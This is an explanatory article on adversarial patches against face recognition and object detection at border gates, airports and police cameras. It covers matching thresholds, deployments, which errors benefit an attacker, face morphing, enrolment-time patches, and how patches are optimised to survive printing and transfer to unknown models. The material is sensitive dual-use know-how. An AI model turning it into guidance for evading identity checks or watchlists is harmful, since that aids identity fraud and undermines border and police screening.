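# Adversarial patches against face and object recognition at borders, airports and in police surveillance

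## What do these recognition systems do, and what is an adversarial patch?

An adversarial patch is a localised pattern optimised to make a recognition model err when the pattern appears in the scene. It can be a sticker, a pair of spectacle frames, a printed shirt or an image on a screen. The model may compare faces or detect people and objects, and border agencies, airports and police forces use both kinds. Passport gates compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph. Police use cameras to search crowds for faces on a watchlist, other surveillance software marks every person in a video, and airport software flags suspect items in X-ray images of bags. In all these settings, people choose what to wear, carry or pack, so they control part of what the sensor records. This makes a physical attack possible, which changes what the sensor records rather than altering the image file after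 capture.

### How a face becomes a match

Face recognition software works in a fixed series of steps: detection, alignment, feature extraction and matching (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*). A detector finds the faces in the camera image and draws a box around each one. The software then locates a few landmarks, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifts, turns and scales the face until they are in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential face recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

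A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face in later steps. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critical study of the technology, describes how information is lost as a surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values is reduced to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to a single score.

The 512 numbers get their meaning from training and do not correspond to features a person would name, such as the width of a nose. *ArcFace* (2018) introduced a training method that many systems still use. Each embedding can be pictured as a point on a sphere, with a centre for each person in the training data. The method penalises the network unless an image is closer to its own person's centre than to anyone else's by a set angle. Over many images, this groups pictures of the same person together and separates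 them from pictures of other people.

To compare two faces, the software measures how closely their embeddings point the same way. For embeddings $x$ and $y$ the cosine similarity is

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line, which is the product of the two vectors' lengths, makes the result depend only on their directions. The result ranges from -1 to 1. In two dimensions, for example, the embedding (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 with (0.8, 0.6) and 0 with (0, 1).

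The last step applies a match threshold, the similarity above which the system counts two faces as the same person. No universal value exists. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a surveillance system for cities, sets the threshold at 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a system for finding missing people in crowds, uses the same kind of embedding but sets it at 0.72, a figure tuned on only 200 pairs of images. At that threshold, 93% of the system's matches were correct, and it found 81% of the pairs that showed the same person.

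### Verification, identification and their errors

Verification (1:1) compares a live face with one reference image, as at a passport gate, and the threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Identification (1:N), such as a police watchlist search, compares the new embedding with every stored one and ranks the stored faces by similarity, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes. A watchlist system also needs a threshold, because most people who walk past a camera are not on the list, and the search still ranks a stored face first for each of them.

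In either kind of comparison, the software can match images of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two images of the same person (a false non-match). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of this software, measures both errors. *A Tale of Two Errors*, by NIST researcher Greg Fiumara, explains that the testers run millions of comparisons, separate the scores of same-person pairs from those of different-person pairs, and count how many fall on the wrong side of a given threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches and more false non-matches.

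The second error, missing a genuine match, depends heavily on the picture. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports autumn 2026 error rates at a threshold where only one in a million comparisons of different people gives a false match. When the test paired visa photographs with pictures from border crossings, the best algorithms missed 0.14% of genuine pairs, or about one in 700. With pictures from self-service border kiosks, where travellers may not face the camera and the lighting varies, the best algorithm missed 3.72%, or about one in 27. Failed matches at kiosks are therefore ordinary, and one alone is weak evidence of an attempted attack.

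Identification makes a false match more likely, because each search involves many comparisons. In the simplest model, which NIST (2022) sets out, the chance that a search wrongly returns somebody is roughly the false match rate times the number of people enrolled, as long as the product is small. With a false match rate of one in a million and 10,000 people on a watchlist, about one in a hundred passers-by would set off a false alert. This is a rough guide, because with some search algorithms the chance doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people enrolled.

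All these rates describe people who present themselves honestly. The false match rate is the chance that a stranger happens to resemble someone closely enough to match, and an attacker who designs an image to produce a match may succeed more often.

### What an object detector produces

Surveillance video and baggage screening use a different kind of model, an object detector, which takes an image and produces a list of boxes. Each box has a class, such as "person" or "knife", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes below a chosen confidence and merges or removes those that overlap heavily, since a detector often proposes several boxes for one object. It then shows the remaining boxes to an operator or passes them to the next program. The crowd system above, for example, first runs a detector called YOLOv8 and passes the faces it finds to the recognition model. If the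 detector misses a person, the recognition model has no face to compare.

Researchers usually grade detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines missed objects and false detections in one number. They count a predicted box as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true object's box enough. A common threshold is that the area the two boxes share is at least half the total area they cover. Researchers then go through the predicted boxes from most to least confident, tracking precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

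Suppose an image shows four people and the detector returns five boxes which, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 when the detector finds the first, second and third person, and it misses the fourth. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If a patch now hides the third person, the score drops to 0.50. A patch that hid nobody but added false boxes with high confidence would also lower the score. A fall in mAP therefore shows that the detector got worse, but not whether it missed the person wearing the patch.

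### From faint perturbations to patches

Research on misleading neural networks began with changes that people could not see. A team led by Christian Szegedy found that a faint perturbation spread across a whole image could make a network give a wrong answer. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues recount two explanations in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). The first was that such images lie in blind spots that even a very large training set does not cover. The second, from later work, was that each unit in a network sums its inputs, so many tiny changes that push in the same direction add up to a large one.

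This type of attack suits someone who can edit the image file, which a traveller at a passport gate cannot do. Faint changes may also be lost when an image is printed and then captured by a camera, though some survive. A team led by Alexey Kurakin printed altered images that still misled image classifiers under different lighting and orientations. For faces, Sharif and colleagues thought success unlikely. When they altered whole faces digitally, every attempt succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 intensity levels per pixel on the face. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than ten times as large.

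A patch gets around this by giving up on invisibility. The attacker changes a small area as strongly as necessary and leaves the rest of the scene alone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the two approaches as formulas. For an image $x$, the faint attack produces

$$x^{adv} = x + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small change to every pixel. The patch attack produces

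$$x^{adv} = (1 - M) \cdot x + M \cdot p$$

where $p$ is the patch and $M$ is a mask, equal to 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. Inside the mask the original image vanishes altogether.

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues used the front of a pair of spectacles as the mask. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, and three of the researchers wore printed versions to mislead face recognition models in an indoor test. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to conceal identity, credits the frames with founding physical attacks on face recognition. The 2016 models were classifiers, which assign each face to one person on a fixed list, here of 10 to 2,622 people. This is an important difference from the models at a modern gate, which compare the embedding of a face with that of a stored photograph.

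The spectacles were also designed for one wearer. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) removed that restriction and gave the technique its name. The patch was a round sticker that worked against many backgrounds and in many positions and sizes. In the demonstration, a standard image classifier labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table beside them, the classifier changed its label to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

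When the researchers pasted a picture of a toaster into their test images as a control, it performed far worse than the patch, so the patch did not work by resembling a toaster. They believe the effect comes from the way classifiers learn. Each training picture has one label, even if it contains several things, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and the optimised pattern is more salient to it than any real object. If they are right, the trick should not carry over directly to object detectors, which can report many things at once. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to find a "toaster" where the patch was and still label the rest of the scene correctly. Hiding a person from a detector would therefore take a patch optimised to make the detector miss people.

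### The vocabulary of attacks

The difficulty of an attack depends first on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameter values. Sharif and colleagues worked this way for most of their experiments, and had trained two of the three networks themselves. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most submit images and see the results. The same researchers tried this on Face++, a commercial recognition service that returned the three most likely names for each image. They succeeded at impersonation for all four pairs of people they tried, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. But they had trained the service on only ten people, and they added the glasses to image files digitally and never printed them.

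An attacker who cannot query the target can only hope that a patch computed on a different model will also work on it, which is called transfer. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by computing a patch on four image classifiers and trying it on a fifth. They also tried a printed patch on a phone app they had not designed it for, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Transfer matters a good deal for borders and policing because, as Wang and colleagues point out, many of the systems used there are custom-built or confidential.

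Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack caused the intended error. The rate depends on what they count as success. When Sharif and colleagues counted only wrong answers with high confidence scores, the rate fell for several of their impersonations.

An attacker usually wants to cause one of two errors, dodging or impersonation. Dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, means preventing a system from recognising a person correctly. Somebody on a police watchlist might wear patterned glasses so that the similarity to their stored photograph falls below the threshold. Impersonation means making a system recognise a person as a specific other person. For example, a traveller who presents somebody else's passport at a gate needs a high similarity to the photograph in it. Dodging should be easier, since any wrong answer is enough.

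A higher threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. Suppose a patch brings the similarity score to 0.5 in both of the surveillance systems described earlier, which have thresholds of 0.72 and 0.35. If the stored face is the wearer's own, the patch dodges the system with the higher threshold but not the other. If the stored face is another person's, the impersonation works only against the system with the lower threshold.

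## What can a checkpoint verify, and who gains from each error?

Whether dodging or impersonation is worth attempting depends on what a checkpoint can verify and what happens after it makes a mistake. A passport gate compares the photograph in the passport's chip with a picture from its own camera. It can check the origin of the chip photograph because the issuing state signed it digitally. No signature can authenticate what stands in front of the camera, so that is where an attacker can introduce an adversarial patch.

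### The signed photograph and the unsigned scene

*Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), which the EU's border agency, Frontex, wrote with national experts, sets out how a gate should check a passport. The traveller lays the passport on a reader, which photographs the page in visible, infrared and ultraviolet light and reads the chip by radio. The chip holds the personal details and the face photograph in separate files, along with a security file that lists a digest of each one. A digest is a short string computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The issuing state signs the list with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature.

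The gate recomputes the photograph's digest and compares it with the one in the signed list. If the two differ, somebody has changed the photograph. A forger could swap the photograph and sign a new list with his own key, so the gate also checks that the key traces back to an already trusted certificate from the issuing country. Frontex warns that the other security checks are worthless without this step. Many chips also support a test that shows nobody has substituted a different chip.

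Nothing comparable exists for the live picture. The software picks a good-quality frame from a series, and Frontex recommends at least 90 pixels between the eyes. This selects a clear image, but that image can still include a well-lit printed pattern. Frontex also recommends a check for fake faces (liveness detection), which is a separate defence with its own weaknesses.

Encrypting the link between a camera and the recognition model does not stop patch attacks. *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), a federal rule from U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), describes a cloud matching service to which every camera connects over an encrypted link. Somebody who taps such a link cannot read the pictures and, if the link also checks for tampering, cannot replace them. This blocks attacks that alter the image file on its way to the model, such as the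 faint digital perturbations described earlier. But a patch is already in the scene when the camera takes the picture, so the link delivers an unaltered image of a face with a patch on it. Having the camera sign each picture would not help either, because the signature would prove only which camera took it. X-ray images of bags have the same limit, because the passenger chooses what is in the bag before it is scanned.

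In the US, CBP uses the passenger list to build a gallery of reference photographs from passports, visas and earlier border crossings before a flight arrives or leaves. The service searches this gallery for the live face, and a match calls up the traveller's record without anyone scanning the passport. CBP therefore uses identification (1:N) where a European gate uses verification (1:1). It keeps the galleries small for speed, which also limits false matches.

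### Where the systems run and who attends them

The largest new deployment in Europe is the Entry/Exit System (EES), which replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals on short stays. The system began operating on 12 October 2025 and reached full deployment on 10 April 2026, according to eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large IT systems. By early December 2026 it had recorded more than 260 million entries and exits and more than 94,000 refusals of entry, according to WAM's *EU border system records more than 94,000 entry refusals* (2026). The refusals are a poor guide to how many impostors the system catches, because the most common reason in the first quarter of 2026 was that travellers had not justified the purpose and conditions of their stay.

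The EES stores a facial image and fingerprints and compares both with the traveller at each crossing (The Brussels Times, *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks*). But in August, Macdonald (2026, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*) reported that authorities were switching the system off when too many passengers arrived at once. A month later, Liang (2026, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*) reported that officials in Brussels had informally allowed the delay in full checks to continue indefinitely. Airports and airlines, which complain of queues of up to five hours, want a permanent right to suspend biometric registration. While the biometric check is off, an impostor has to get past an officer but not a recognition model, so a patch would serve no purpose.

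Some border posts also have automated gates, where the traveller faces a machine and staff watch from a distance. Frontex recommends that the operator's screen show the chip photograph next to the live one. Staff can therefore catch a visible patch if they look at the travellers the software accepts as well as those it rejects.

At US airports, an officer photographs arriving travellers in person. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had installed this facial recognition system at 238 airports by 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022). Since 26 December 2025, a new rule has allowed the government to photograph all non-citizens on entry and departure. US citizens can decline to be photographed. CBP expects to cover arrivals and departures at every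 commercial airport and seaport within three to five years.

Departures get less attention, as U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers are not normally stationed at the gate, and the camera may belong to the airline or the airport. Some airlines let passengers board themselves with a face match instead of a boarding pass. If the service finds no match, CBP notifies an enforcement team on its mobile devices, and the team may decide to come to the gate.

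The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers before they reach the gates, runs separate systems. TSA's *Facial Recognition Technology* describes the standard one, in which a scanner compares the passenger's face with the photograph on an identity document while an officer stands at the podium. Passengers can refuse the photograph and have the officer check the document instead. According to the fact sheet, the scanners are at nearly 84 airports, with plans for more than 400. A newer programme for pre-approved travellers, Touchless ID, compares the face with a gallery of passport or visa photographs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). HSToday's *TSA PreCheck Touchless ID Expanding to 37 More Airports by Spring* reports that it was running at 28 airports, with 37 more due by spring 2026.

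Police use face recognition on people who have not presented themselves for a check. In Britain, the best-known users of live facial recognition are the Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police. Their cameras, often mounted on a van, film people walking past. When the software matches a face to a watchlist photo, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. In Moscow, police use face recognition on a citywide network of fixed cameras, most of which have no officer nearby. In both systems, people examine the alerts, but nobody reviews all the faces that did not trigger one.

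### What follows from each error

The same error can help an attacker in one place and expose him in another.

| Setting | Dodging: the system misses a match | Impersonation: the system matches the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Automated passport gate | Staff examine the traveller and the passport | The gate accepts someone carrying another person's passport |
| US airport arrival | The officer scans the passport; a second mismatch leads to further inspection | The officer interviews the traveller under a false identity |
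| US departure gate | Staff check the passport, and a CBP team may come | The government records the departure of someone who may not have left |
| Police watchlist camera | No alert | Officers may stop the wearer as a wanted person |

A traveller at a gate usually has little to gain from using a patch to avoid a match. Someone with a genuine passport wants to match the photograph, and an impostor fails to match it even without a patch. In both cases, a failed match sends the traveller to an officer. The DHS audit covers 51.1 million arrivals between May 2019 and September 2021. CBP sent about 23,000 of them, or one in 2,200, to a second inspection because their faces did not match their documents. It identified 39 impostors over the period, or one for every 590 referrals, so the referred traveller is nearly always honest.

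This means routine can weaken the fallback check by officers. In covert tests in 2018 and 2019, CBP officers did not always identify testers posing as impostors. CBP later removed officers' power to override a mismatch for anyone aged 14 or over, and it now requires a supervisor's approval before such a traveller can leave inspection. The number of impostors who got through is unknown. DHS OIG says its analysis could not count people with fraudulent documents whom the software had accepted, or impostors whom the second inspection had cleared. The analysis also left out departures because the exit programme kept no data on mismatches.

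CBP's later totals are much larger. Identity Week's *CBP doubles down on seamless global entry* reports an agency official's figures of 803 million travellers processed and 22,000 interceptions of people with false or fraudulent identities. That is one interception per 36,500 travellers, compared with one impostor per 1.3 million in the audit. The audit covers only airport arrivals, which may explain part of the difference. Neither figure shows how many impostors passed, so they can't show how well the system would stop an attacker with a patch.

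Dodging is useful when a missing match is the normal result. Most people who pass a police camera are not on the watchlist, so a wanted person who avoids a match produces the same result as most other people. Police can discover a false alert by checking the person's identity, but they discover a miss only if they find the person some other way or test the system by sending people with known faces past the camera. A lowered head or a scarf may also prevent a match, so a patch is useful to the wearer only if it works better or attracts less notice.

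Border agencies run searches of this kind too. The Brussels Times reports that biometric checks in Romania showed one person was using two identities with separate documents. Different member states had already refused this traveller entry three times. If the search had missed the earlier record, the traveller would have looked like a newcomer. Unlike a street camera, the EES also takes fingerprints, which a patch on the face does not change. But in the first quarter of 2026 eu-LISA counted 978,940 exemptions from fingerprinting, mainly for children under 12 and people who physically cannot give prints. For these travellers, the EES has only a face image.

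Impersonation matters most at the passport gate, where it defeats the purpose of the check. In 2015, Frontex recommended a threshold at which the software wrongly accepts at most one impostor in 1,000 and rejects at most 5% of genuine travellers. That false-match limit is a thousand times looser than the one-in-a-million rate in the NIST results described earlier, though an operator can set a stricter one. More importantly, Frontex notes that such rates normally assume passive impostors, who make no effort to resemble the person in the photograph.

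The method Frontex suggests for monitoring a working gate is also unlikely to reveal rare patch attacks. The software compares each live face with the chip photographs of the last ten travellers and counts how many of these mismatched pairs score above the threshold. After at least 30,000 comparisons, the operator can estimate the false match rate for local lighting and travellers. But this estimate would hardly change if one traveller in a million wore a patch that worked every time.

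If the first comparison fails, the gate's software can try further frames until it finds a match or runs out of time. An impostor therefore needs to score above the threshold in only one frame, while someone trying to dodge recognition must stay below it in every frame. This partly offsets the advantage that dodging otherwise has.

The person who benefits from impersonation at a departure gate may be somewhere else. US exit cameras are meant partly to find people who have overstayed their visas. DHS estimated that about 854,000 of the people due to leave by air or sea in fiscal year 2022 had overstayed. If someone else departed under an overstayer's identity, the record would show that the overstayer had left. But at a police camera, impersonating a person on the watchlist draws attention to the wearer. It could still be a nuisance on a larger scale, because each false alert takes up an officer's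 time.

### When one signed photograph matches two people

The digital signature on a passport's chip proves that nobody has altered the photograph since the state issued the passport, but not that the photograph shows only one person. Face morphing blends photographs of two people into one image. If one of them, an accomplice with a clean record, applies for a passport with the blended image and the passport office accepts it, the state signs it. Both people may then match the photograph on the chip without wearing a patch or altering the passport.

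The embeddings introduced earlier show why this is possible. Suppose that two people have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0. An image with the embedding (0.71, 0.71) lies halfway between them and has a similarity of 0.71 to each. More generally, if one reference lies in the average direction of $n$ people whose embeddings are all at right angles, its similarity to each of them is

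$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The score is 0.58 for three people and 0.50 for four. Of the two surveillance systems from the previous section, the one with a threshold of 0.72 would narrowly reject even two people, while the one with a threshold of 0.35 would accept up to eight. In real cases, a new photograph never gives quite the same embedding as the old one, which lowers the scores, but two people who resemble each other start with closer embeddings, which raises them.

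NIST runs public tests of both recognition and detection on such images. NIST's *FATE MORPH* explains that the recognition test measures the share of morphs that match both people in them, at a threshold where one in 10,000 comparisons of different people gives a false match. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST's Mei Ngan showed results for leading developers over seven years. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that their algorithms had become much better at matching genuine pairs but little, if any, less vulnerable to morphs. One plausible reason is that a model trained to recognise a person despite changes in age, lighting and pose also learns to tolerate some of the differences that blending introduces.

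Detection is therefore a separate task. A single-image detector looks for traces of blending in the photograph, which suits a passport office. A differential detector also has a trusted picture of the person, such as one taken at the border, and can compare the two for inconsistencies. A leading differential detector cited by Ngan caught about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in a hundred.

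The detector's usefulness depends on how rare morphs are. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 carries one. Among a million travellers, the detector would catch 72 of 100 morphs and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 140 would be real. A border post could not send that many people to an officer without long delays. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. NIST's summary table uses a stricter setting of three false alarms in 1,000. That would reduce the false alarms here to about 3,000 but let more morphs through.

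Officers are not a reliable substitute. In a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented at the same workshop, untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended images as a match for the fraudster. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that explaining morphs to them improved the result by only 10%. Robertson recommended choosing officers with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces.

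Ngan also argued for more trusted ways of taking the photograph. If an official takes it, the applicant cannot submit a blended file. But the camera then records another unsigned scene, and the applicant controls what appears in it.

### A patch worn only at enrolment

In *UniID*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, Wu, Cheng and colleagues studied an attack at this point in systems that control access to buildings. An authorised insider wears a patch only while registering their face. The patch shifts the stored embedding towards those of one or more accomplices, but keeps it close enough to the insider's own that the insider still matches. Afterwards, they can all enter under the insider's name without a patch.

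For the physical test, the researchers recruited 20 volunteers and attacked two commercial products, ArcSoft and Face++, at the thresholds their makers recommend. They had no access to either product's internals, so they computed the patches on other models and relied on the patches transferring to the products. They counted an attack as a success only if every accomplice matched.

With one accomplice, the attack succeeded in 87% of trials on Face++ and 86% on ArcSoft. With two, the rates were 41% and 47%, and with three or more they were at most 2%. This decline fits the geometry above, since each extra person pulls the stored embedding in another direction. The decline was steeper with printed patches. When the researchers added patches to image files instead, attacks with three accomplices still succeeded in 20% of attempts on Face++ and 12% on ArcSoft.

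The high digital success rates for pairs also depend on choosing suitable accomplices. In a first digital trial against one open model, with people picked at random, the attack worked for 9 of 10 single accomplices but only 10 of 45 pairs. The researchers then selected people whose embeddings were close to the insider's and to one another's. With full knowledge of the models, the attack then worked for an average of 87% of pairs across six models.

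The attack's success rate also depended on lighting. It stayed above 80% in ordinary indoor light, between 200 and 400 lux, but fell to nearly 10% at 600 lux, where the camera could overexpose the face. Wu and colleagues also considered a stricter threshold as a defence, which let in fewer accomplices but, at the strictest settings they tried, shut out nearly 40% of legitimate users. Two existing methods for detecting patches did not stop the attack on one of the open models, where it still worked for a single accomplice 79% of the time.

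The attack requires that nobody object to a printed patch across the user's brow and nose during enrolment. The researchers surveyed 52 users of face authentication, and about 85% said that nobody had supervised them when they registered. The sample is small and concerns face authentication in general, not passports. A clerk photographing passport applicants would probably ask for the patch to be removed, and the researchers concede that it might alert a guard. At an airport, the closest match to their experiment would be a staff door with lax registration. Once an altered embedding is in that door's database, the camera there can't catch the attack by looking for a patch, because nobody wears one when using the door.

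## How is a patch designed to survive being printed and filmed?

A computer designs an adversarial patch by starting with an arbitrary pattern, measuring its effect on a recognition model, adjusting the pattern slightly to strengthen that effect, and repeating the process many times. With white-box access, the computer can calculate how the model's output would respond to a small change in each pixel of the patch. These values, called the gradient, show which way to adjust the pattern. A patch that works in an image file may still fail on paper, in different light or against a different model, so researchers include these variations in the calculation.

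### The two objectives

A dodging patch should make the wearer's embedding as unlike the embedding of their stored photograph as possible:

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p} \; S\big(f(A(x,p)),\, f(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

An impersonation patch should make it as similar as possible to another person's:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \; S\big(f(A(x,p)),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture of the wearer, $p$ is the patch, and $A(x,p)$ is the picture with the patch in place. The recognition model $f$ turns a picture into an embedding, and $S$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the wearer's stored photograph, and $x_{\text{target}}$ is a photograph of the person the wearer wants to pass for. $p^{*}$ is the patch that gives the lowest value for "arg min" or the highest for "arg max".

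An attacker can design a dodging patch without the stored photograph. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses another picture of the wearer instead, since two pictures of the same person normally have similar embeddings.

Attacks on object detectors need a different objective because detectors produce boxes instead of embeddings. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) minimise the highest score that a person detector gives to any candidate box. If that score falls below the detector's cut-off, the software discards every box and reports no people.

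### How far the score must move

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two photographs of the same person have a similarity score of 0.65, photographs of two strangers score 0.05, and the match threshold is 0.30. To dodge, a patch must lower the wearer's score by at least 0.35. To impersonate the stranger, it must raise the score by slightly more than 0.25. The table shows how these amounts change if the operator chooses another threshold.

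| Match threshold | Fall needed for dodging | Rise needed for impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The two distances always add up to 0.60, the gap between the genuine pair and the strangers. Changing the threshold therefore makes one attack harder and the other easier by the same amount. To make both harder, the operator would need a model that separates people more widely.

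At a threshold of 0.30, impersonation needs a smaller change in similarity score than dodging does. Dodging is still supposed to be the easier attack, because direction matters as well as distance. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional embedding space are almost always close to perpendicular, so a disturbance that turns the embedding in a random direction tends to pull every similarity score towards 0. This helps a person trying to dodge, who starts at 0.65, but not an impersonator, who starts at 0.05 and has to turn the embedding towards one particular point.

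Tests of real models are consistent with this. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked 15 face recognition models in *RobFR* by adding faint noise across the whole face. When they had full knowledge of the model and used their strongest method, impersonation took a smaller change to the image than dodging on 14 of the 15 models. When they computed the noise on one model and used it against another, impersonation was harder than dodging. An attack that transfers imperfectly still disturbs the embedding, which may be enough for dodging.

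### Averaging over angle, size and light

A pattern optimised for a single picture tends to fit that picture too closely. When the wearer turns their head or steps into the shade, the model receives different pixel values and the effect may vanish. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by simulating such changes during the optimisation. They called the method expectation over transformation. Applied to dodging, it gives

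$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[S\big(f(t(A(x,p))),\, f(x_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

where $t$ is one change to the picture, such as a rotation or a loss of brightness, and $T$ is the range of changes the designer expects, with their probabilities. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over that range. The computer cannot try every possible change, so at each step it draws a few at random and improves the pattern for those.

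Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one pattern lowers the wearer's score to 0.10 when they face the camera but only to 0.60 when they turn slightly. Another pattern lowers it to 0.25 in both positions. The averages are 0.35 and 0.25, so the method selects the second pattern, even though it is weaker from the front. With a threshold of 0.30, the second pattern works in both positions, while the first works only when the wearer faces the camera.

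Athalye and colleagues tested the idea on a standard image classifier, with full access to the model. They altered 1,000 images to make the classifier give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then made 1,000 variations of each altered image by changing its size, angle, position, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label 96% of the time.

They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimised for the label "rifle" and a baseball optimised for "espresso". For these objects, they simulated viewpoint, distance, lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors. They photographed each object 100 times from various angles. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. It labelled the turtle correctly in 2% and the baseball in 10%.

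Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial image generally needs larger changes to work under a wider range of conditions. A patch can already use any colour at full strength, so it may instead have to cover a larger area, or its effect may be weaker in each condition.

The simulation also has to be realistic. The printed objects worked because the simulated conditions were close enough to the real ones, but a patch isn't designed to handle conditions left out of the simulation. Faces are difficult to simulate because they are curved and move. *Face De-Identification* describes later methods that model how a sticker bends on skin and how a lens distorts colours. One method simulates a complete 3D face, including shape and lighting.

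### Smooth patterns and printable colours

A camera loses the fine detail of a distant patch because several printed dots fall on a single pixel of the sensor, which records roughly their average. A fine black-and-white checkerboard, for example, turns plain grey. Bagley and colleagues point out that software causes a similar loss when it resizes an image before passing it to the model.

Researchers therefore penalise patterns with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The usual measure is total variation:

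$$TV(p) = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{d_{\text{below}}^2 + d_{\text{right}}^2}$$

where $d_{\text{below}}$ is the difference in value between a pixel and the one below it, and $d_{\text{right}}$ is the difference between that pixel and the one to its right. The total is low for a pattern of broad, even areas and high for speckle.

A second penalty deals with colour, because a printer cannot reproduce every colour that an image file can contain. The non-printability score (NPS) is low when the colours in the patch are close to colours the printer can produce. The computer then minimises a weighted sum:

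$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha \, TV(p) + \beta \, NPS(p)$$

For dodging, $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the average similarity from the previous formula. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much attack strength the designer gives up for smoothness and printability. Both penalties come from the 2016 experiment with printed spectacle frames. Bagley and colleagues left out the colour penalty because they displayed their patches on a screen.

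In principle, each penalty makes the patch weaker in the image file, because it steers the computer away from patterns that would otherwise be the strongest, but how much weaker varies in practice. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues optimised stripes and chevrons for painting on the face, once with any colours and once with a fixed set. In simulation, free-colour chevrons optimised on the TransFace model reduced its recognition rate to 47%, compared with 96% for the fixed set. FaceNet's recognition rate fell below 4% in both cases.

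Limiting a patch's colours can make it more effective. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, found that greyscale patches succeeded in 81% of digital trials against an ArcFace model, compared with 70% for colour patches. They searched by trial and error instead of following a gradient, and this kind of search works better when there are fewer patterns to try.

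The evidence on smoothness is less clear. Leonenkova and colleagues displayed patches on a phone and expected them to work better without the smoothness penalty, since nothing had to be printed. But against a real camera, the version with the penalty succeeded in 56% of trials and the version without it in 48%. With five volunteers and 125 trials per version, the difference could be due to chance. Smoothness may still help without a printer, because the camera has to capture the pattern from a screen.

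Making a patch look natural also restricts its design, and how much this weakens the attack depends on what the attacker knows. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tested patches against systems that search for other pictures of the same person, using mAP to measure how highly the systems ranked the correct pictures. In the white-box test, an unrestricted patch lowered mAP from 90% to 0.4%, and a natural-looking one lowered it to 5%. In the black-box test, the unrestricted patch again lowered mAP to 0.4%, but the natural-looking one lowered it only from 72% to 43%.

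### Why a patch can work on an unfamiliar model

An attacker who relies on transfer optimises the patch on a stand-in model, called a surrogate. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), this can work because models learn whatever patterns in their training data help them give correct answers. Some of these patterns predict well on ordinary images but are brittle, so a small, deliberate change can reverse them. Because the patterns are in the data, models trained on separate samples of similar data tend to learn the same ones. An attack that exploits them in one model can therefore work on another.

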